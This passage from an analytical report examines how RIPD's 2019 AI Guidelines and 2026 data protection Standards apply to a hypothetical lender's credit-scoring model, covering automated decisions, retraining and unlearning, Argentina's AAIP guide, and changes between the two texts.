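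RIPD advises controllers to program AI systems to respond in an orderly way to people's requests about their personal data, through simple and free procedures. National law sets the deadlines and the grounds for refusal, which may include a legal obligation to keep the data or the needs of a contract. It should also let people complain to the data protection authority if the controller refuses or does not answer.

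### Challenging an automated refusal

Article 29 of RIPD's 2017 Standards gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluates them, if those decisions have legal effects or significantly affect them. The article explicitly includes predictions of a person's economic situation, reliability or behaviour, so it closely describes the lender's model. The 2026 Standards changed the rules on automated decisions and on objection.

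The right does not apply if the automated processing is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, is authorised by national law, or is based on the person's demonstrable consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, receive an explanation, express a view and challenge the decision. Article 29 provides none of these safeguards when the lender relies on the national law exception.

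The Guidelines recommend broader protection. RIPD advises controllers to guarantee people a way to challenge decisions wherever the main right does not apply, and to offer human intervention whenever they use automated processing. The applicant's protection therefore depends on how the lender reached its decision.

| How the lender decided | What article 29 gives the applicant | What the Guidelines add |
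|---|---|---|
| Automatically, with no exception | A right not to be subject to the decision | Human intervention and an explanation |
| Automatically, under the contract or consent exception | Human intervention, an explanation, a chance to give her view and a challenge | Little of substance |
| Automatically, as national law authorises | No safeguards | Human intervention, an explanation, a chance to give her view and a challenge |
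| A loan officer decided with the model's help | Nothing, if the officer's part was real | Information about the model's reasoning |

The lender would probably rely on the contract exception. But its loan officers used to assess applications themselves, so it would have to show why automation is now necessary for making a loan and not merely cheaper. It could rely on consent only if it could prove that the applicant gave it, which would be hard with tacit consent because that may leave no record.

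Neither text has a test for real human involvement. An officer who approves 200 refusals in a morning has technically taken part in each one. A reasonable minimum is that the officer looks at the applicant's data and has the authority to overrule the model. The same should apply to human intervention after a complaint. In this case, a reviewer could correct the record and approve the loan after checking the bank statements, but would miss the mistake by only confirming that the software had worked properly.

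National law may give the applicant a simpler route. Brian Nougrères describes several such rules as they stood in 2023:

- In Colombia, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its objective reasons in writing if she asks.
- Ecuador's right to a reasoned explanation covers decisions based only *or partly* on automated assessments, so it could apply even if a loan officer had the final say.
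- Uruguay's law mentions credit by name and entitles the affected person to information about both the assessment criteria and the program.
- Peru exempts decisions made in negotiating or concluding a contract, which would cover many loan applications, but preserves the person's chance to defend her point of view.

The Colombian rule may be the most useful of the four to this applicant because she would not first have to prove that a machine made the decision.

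The procedural rules in article 32 of RIPD's 2017 Standards cover access, rectification, deletion, objection and portability, but not the right concerning automated decisions. Deadlines for human review therefore depend on national law. Under the preamble, every state should still let people complain to its supervisory authority about violations of their data protection rights.

### Keeping the system accurate

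The disputed payment is a data quality problem that the lender should have been checking for anyway. RIPD advises controllers to review their algorithms periodically so that the data behind decisions stay accurate, complete and up to date. It also advises them to classify the data precisely and prevent changes that would make the data untrue. A lender could compare a sample of recorded missed payments with bank statements every few months. If it finds that a software fault created false entries, it should look for everyone affected rather than wait for complaints.

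If unemployment rises, a lender's model trained when unemployment was lower will underestimate defaults, even if every record is accurate. In discussing proportionality, the Guidelines advise developers to monitor the model's accuracy as it receives new data. The lender could compare predicted and actual defaults each quarter. If the model predicted that 8% of approved borrowers would default and 12% did, it would need retraining.

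RIPD also calls for regular evaluations of whether the system meets legal requirements, and for audits, especially in critical situations. It sets no timetable and does not require an outside auditor, so a lender could audit itself. The lender should revisit its impact assessment when these checks uncover new risks.

### Retention and deletion

Under article 19 of RIPD's 2017 Standards, the lender must delete or anonymise data that it no longer needs for its purposes or legal obligations. The Guidelines tell it to set retention periods for its AI systems and storage media, without suggesting how long, and to destroy the media so that the data can't be recovered. The lender has reason to keep refused applications for a while, because applicants may challenge the decisions and the bias statistics depend on these records. A sensible limit would be the national deadline for complaints, after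 which the lender could keep only totals. It also has to find copies in backups and at the outside firm, whose contract should already require deletion.

Trained models are a harder problem. The applicant's earlier loan was probably among the records used for training. If she later asks for deletion, the lender can remove her data from its database, but this won't change the model's weights. Article 27 entitles people to deletion from the controller's "systems", and neither the Standards nor the Guidelines explain whether this includes a model trained on their data.

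*Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed research and regulators' guidance on the GDPR's correction and erasure requirements, and concluded that many of them are not yet technically achievable. Models can memorise and reveal training data, but a controller often cannot tell what a model has retained about a particular person. The most reliable remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without that person's data, which can be very expensive. Legal opinion is divided on whether people can demand retraining. Some scholars cited in the paper believe they can, while the French data protection authority accepts that a controller may in principle refuse because of the cost.

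Machine unlearning is an alternative that takes less computation and tries to remove the influence of selected records from an existing model. Exact methods guarantee that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on the records. Approximate methods only suppress the records' influence, and there is no standard way to check the result. Unlearning can also make a model less accurate or affect some groups more than others, so the lender would have to repeat its bias checks. Someone who queried the model before and after unlearning could also infer the deleted data from what had changed.

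This lender could not reasonably call retraining too burdensome, since a formula with three factors takes seconds to retrain. Removing one customer among thousands would also barely change the weights. The lender could remove the records of customers who request deletion and retrain at fixed intervals, provided that it still has grounds to keep everyone else's records. This would be harder with a dynamic model, which learns continually. As Grasshoff and colleagues explain, each version of such a model depends on its predecessors, so one deletion request can affect every later version. A lender that expects these requests has a practical reason to choose a static model.

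## How have member authorities used the Guidelines?

The Guidelines are not binding, so the authorities that approved them could decide how to use them. They could cite the text in their own publications, give similar advice, or rely on it when deciding a case or drafting a law. Only reliance in a decision or a law would show that the Guidelines changed what an authority did. A citation shows that officials knew the text, and similar advice is weak evidence of influence, because the Network took some of its wording from the Brussels declaration and the Council of Europe, and other regulators could have used the same sources.

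Argentina's 2024 guide to AI and the Network's 2026 Standards both cite the Guidelines, but neither credits them with a particular rule.

### Argentina's guide

Argentina's data protection authority, the Agencia de Acceso a la Información Pública (AAIP), has a seat on the Network's executive committee. In June 2024 it published a preliminary version of its *Guía para entidades públicas y privadas en materia de Transparencia*, for public bodies and companies that develop or use AI. The guide lists the Guidelines in its bibliography and mentions them in one sentence of an annex on the history of international standards, as a complement to the General Recommendations.

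A footnote in the main text lists the sources of the guide's advice on data protection as Argentina's data protection law of 2000, the modernised Convention 108, and the good practices and international standards in a bill that the government sent to Congress in 2023. The footnote does not mention the Guidelines, though they may have had some influence through that bill. By contrast, *Guía de implementación de cláusulas contractuales modelo para la transferencia internacional*, a guide to model contracts for sending data abroad that is also on Argentina's official law site, states that the substance of its clauses follows the Network's 2017 Standards.

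Some of the advice in AAIP's AI guide is close to the Network's. The guide tells developers to reduce unnecessary or redundant data during development and training, in almost the same words as the Guidelines. But the Guidelines credit that item to the Council of Europe's guidelines on AI, which AAIP could have consulted directly. Both texts also tell controllers to inform people when they interact directly with an AI system or when an AI system processes their data. That advice was already in the Brussels declaration, which Argentina co-sponsored.

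The two documents differ more in form. AAIP's document follows the order of a project, with four stages adapted from the OECD: design, verification and validation, implementation, and operation and maintenance. Each stage ends with a short list of recommendations. A lender planning its training data would find the advice on legal basis, minimisation, quality and retention together under design. This arrangement also leads to some repetition, since security comes up at every stage.

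AAIP is also more specific about what a team should produce. It recommends separate data sets for training, testing and validation, and a gradual move from anonymised data to real records in a controlled environment. It suggests publishing a statement that names the people responsible for approving and monitoring the system, validating the data and answering complaints. Once the system is running, the organisation should publish a fact sheet covering the system's purpose, risk level, data sources, human supervision and how to challenge its decisions. A refused loan applicant could then find out where to complain without first making an access request.

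AAIP is less demanding about impact assessments than the literal wording of the Guidelines. It expects them mainly from organisations that process large volumes of data, use sensitive data, or systematically evaluate people by automated means. The lender would still need an impact assessment. AAIP also recommends plotting the probability of each risk against its impact. Although the Guidelines include no advice on when to stop a project, AAIP advises that a project with a high-risk result should probably be rejected and redesigned.

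A national authority can also settle questions that the Network had to leave open. Argentine law requires consent to be free, express and informed, so AAIP does not offer tacit consent as an option. The law makes exceptions, including one for operations by financial institutions that might help an Argentine lender.

The 2023 bill, which AAIP drafted, would go further than the Guidelines on automated decisions. It covers decisions based partly on automated processing, defined as decisions made without significant human intervention. If a company withheld an explanation to protect a trade secret, the authority could audit the system for discrimination or error. These proposals resemble parts of the 2026 Standards, but the Guidelines contain neither rule, so the resemblance is not evidence that they influenced either text.

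### Joint action and the end of INAI

On 8 May 2023 the Network announced a coordinated action on OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. The Network cannot impose sanctions, so the action's force depends on each authority's powers under its own law. Several parts of the Guidelines are relevant to a chatbot, including the advice on finding a legal basis for training data and on telling people that they are dealing with an AI. But an authority could raise both points under its national statute without consulting the Guidelines, so the announcement is evidence that members cooperated, but not by itself that they relied on the Guidelines.

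Mexico has since abolished INAI, the authority that drafted the 2017 Standards. Congress approved the constitutional change in late 2024, and a law of March 2025 gave INAI's data protection work to a federal ministry, the Secretariat for Anti-Corruption and Good Governance. This is hard to reconcile with article 42 of RIPD's 2026 Standards, which calls for authorities that are fully autonomous and take no instructions, although the article accepts "functionally effective" autonomy where full autonomy is not feasible.

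The change also makes it harder to tell who in Mexico is now responsible for the Guidelines. The OECD's online catalogue of AI policies has an entry for them, *Orientaciones Específicas para el Cumplimiento de los Principios y Derechos*, which describes a different body, Mexico's new Agency for Digital Transformation and Telecommunications. The entry does not show that the agency applies the Guidelines.

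### From the Guidelines to the 2026 Standards

Work on the revision included *Actualización de los estándares de protección de datos de la Red Iberoamericana*, a 255-page study by the legal scholar Nelson Remolina Angarita. The study compares international texts and national laws, examines the challenges of AI and neurotechnology, and suggests amendments to the 2017 Standards. It covers a 2023 proposal by the Global Privacy Assembly (formerly the ICDPPC), a 2024 United Nations proposal, a draft Inter-American convention and the EU's AI Act. It therefore gave those revising the Standards many possible models besides the Guidelines.

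In the final text of RIPD's 2026 Standards, an unnumbered paragraph after the tenth recital lists the Guidelines, along with the General Recommendations, among the texts taken into consideration. The members thus acknowledged the Guidelines collectively, in a document written to guide legislatures. But no article cites them, so the text does not show which advice, if any, the drafters used. The table therefore compares content without claiming where each rule came from.

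| Subject and 2026 article | Already in the 2019 advice | New in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse of data (17.2) | A distinction between compatible and incompatible purposes | Six factors for judging compatibility, including safeguards for AI training |
| Minimisation (18.1) | Use as little personal data as possible | Using AI does not by itself justify mass collection |
| Data quality (19.1) | Periodic review and monitoring for bias and accuracy | Representative data, and regular checks on the system's inferences |
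| Objection (28.3) | No rule specific to AI | An unconditional right where AI processing rests on legitimate interests |
| Automated decisions (29) | Human intervention, an explanation and a chance to challenge | Coverage of "essentially" automated decisions, and a standard for human reviewers |
| Processors (34.3) | Supervision of AI providers by the controller | A duty on providers to explain their systems to the controller |
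| Impact assessment (41) | Study of necessity, proportionality, risks and safeguards | Algorithmic governance, and in some cases consultation of data subjects and the authority |

### Reusing and choosing training data

The Guidelines gave the lender no test for whether training a model was compatible with its original reason for collecting customers' records. Article 17.2 of RIPD's 2026 Standards now lists what to consider: the link between the two purposes, the nature of the data, the context of collection, technical and organisational safeguards, people's reasonable expectations, and governance measures, particularly when the data will train or improve an AI system.

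The lender would have a reasonable case on the first factor, since predicting repayment is close to the business of lending. Its case on customers' expectations would be weaker, especially for those who repaid their loans years ago. Removing names and keeping a record of how it used the data would help. The lender cannot rely on compatibility for data it originally processed on the basis of consent.

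The article does not make clear whether a compatible new purpose still needs a new legal basis. Its first paragraph keeps the 2017 rule that a new purpose needs one of the recognised legal bases, but its second allows a new purpose if the controller has first confirmed that it is compatible. A lender could read the second paragraph as an alternative to finding a new basis, and a regulator as an additional condition. Until national law settles the point, the lender would be wise to satisfy both paragraphs. The list of factors closely resembles article 6(4) of the GDPR, which is a more likely model than the Guidelines.

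The 2026 Standards also define scientific research, which the Guidelines had left to national law. The definition allows research to have a commercial aim, but the work must also be intended to add to general knowledge and the well-being of society. A credit model built for one lender's own use would still have difficulty qualifying.

The new rule on minimisation repeats the 2017 principle and adds that AI does not justify indiscriminate collection. A lender could not defend collecting 200 fields on each customer merely by arguing that machine learning works better with more data. But article 19.1 requires reasonable measures to make the data representative, which may mean including more people, such as more street vendors in the lender's case. The lender can follow both rules by limiting the number of fields rather than the number of customers.

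Article 19.1 also applies the data quality requirement to results, not just records. The lender would have to check periodically whether estimates such as the refused applicant's 20% are accurate and proportionate. The Guidelines already recommended monitoring a model's accuracy, but they did so under proportionality, and their advice on data quality was mainly about input data.

### Leaving an AI system

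The right to object changed the most. RIPD's 2017 Standards required a person to have a legitimate reason arising from their own situation, except for direct marketing. Article 28.3 of the 2026 Standards lets people object without conditions when a controller relies on legitimate interests to develop or operate an AI system. A former customer could therefore tell the lender to stop using her payment history for training without explaining why.

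The Guidelines contain no precursor to this rule. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object in the same circumstances, as part of a package of GDPR amendments. The Guidelines are therefore an unlikely source, although the resemblance does not prove that the Network copied the Commission.

The second paragraph of article 28.3 limits the right. It requires controllers to take "reasonable" measures to make objection effective, taking into account cases where deleting the data, or fully ceasing to use them, is not technically or materially feasible. This could excuse a company that has trained a very large model on millions of people's data, but it would not excuse the lender, whose three-factor formula takes seconds to retrain. Article 27, on deletion, covers people who object under article 28.1 but does not mention those who object under 28.3, so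 a customer who objects under 28.3 may need another ground for having her record erased.

The general right to object also became narrower, and now applies only where the processing rests on the public interest, the exercise of public powers or legitimate interests. If the lender relies on its contract with an applicant to run the model, she has no right to object under article 28. The lender's choice of legal basis matters more than it did in 2019. Article 12 also sets stricter terms for relying on legitimate interests: the interest must be real and lawful, there must be no less intrusive alternative that works equally well, and the lender must weigh the effect on its customers.

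### Decisions, providers and assessments

Under the 2017 Standards, a lender could try to avoid the rule on solely automated decisions by having an officer approve each loan refusal. Article 29 of RIPD's 2026 Standards covers decisions based "exclusively or essentially" on automated processing. The rule would probably still apply if an officer approved 200 refusals in a morning, although the Standards do not define "essentially".

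When an applicant is entitled to human intervention, the reviewer must be able to understand the main basis of the system, assess its results critically and depart from them with reasons. The Guidelines did not include this requirement. The applicant is also entitled to learn the main criteria and determining factors behind the decision, which in her case should include the disputed missed payment. Under Article 16, the lender must provide some of this information earlier, in a privacy notice that describes the AI system's role, how far the decision is automated, the main variables or criteria, and the system's relevant limitations.

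To provide these explanations, the lender needs information from the firm that built the model. The Guidelines advised the lender to supervise outside providers and give them specific instructions. Article 34.3 adds a contractual duty for the provider to supply information about how the system works, its limitations, data quality, security and risk management, but only the information the lender needs to meet its own obligations. The article does not give the lender a right to the source code, and it still does not settle who keeps the trained model when the contract ends.

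The 2026 Standards keep the high-risk threshold for impact assessments and do not adopt the Guidelines' rule, which, read literally, calls for an assessment whenever personal data is used. Article 41 names AI among the technologies that deserve particular attention. Its list of suggested cases includes automated recommendations or decisions that affect access to essential services, which would probably cover the lender's model.

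The assessment should also describe how the controller will supervise the system and trace its operation. The controller must ask data subjects for their opinion when the case warrants it, a step the Guidelines don't include. If the assessment shows that the processing could be high-risk without suitable safeguards, the controller must consult the authority before processing begins. Under the Guidelines, it only had to keep the assessment ready for an inspection or dispute.

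### Where the two texts disagree

The preamble to the 2026 Standards cites the Guidelines, but the Standards did not adopt all of the Guidelines' advice. Article 13 still requires the controller to prove that consent came through a declaration or a clear affirmative action, so the Guidelines' option of tacit consent is as hard to justify as before.

The Guidelines now conflict with RIPD's 2026 Standards on sensitive data. The Guidelines allow automated decisions to use such data if the person consents or local law provides an exception. Article 10 of the Standards no longer lists consent as an exception, although national law may add other exceptions. A lender that asked applicants to volunteer their ethnic origin for bias checks would therefore need a ground other than consent. It might rely on the exception for statistical purposes if its use of the data was proportionate and it had suitable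 safeguards.

The Guidelines still offer more protection than article 29 in one respect. When national law authorises an automated decision, article 29 provides none of the safeguards that the Guidelines advise controllers to offer.

Most of the article references in the Guidelines still lead to the right subject in the 2026 Standards, but those for legitimation (article 11) and lawfulness (article 14) do not. The 2026 Standards combine both subjects in article 12, use article 11 for a general list of principles, and use article 14 for children's consent. The conditions for consent have moved from article 12 to 13, and the rules on sensitive data from article 9 to 10. Some headings in the published text are also wrong. Article 18, on minimisation, has the heading for purpose; article 30, on portability, has the heading for objection; and article 44, on compensation, repeats the heading of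 article 43, on complaints and sanctions.
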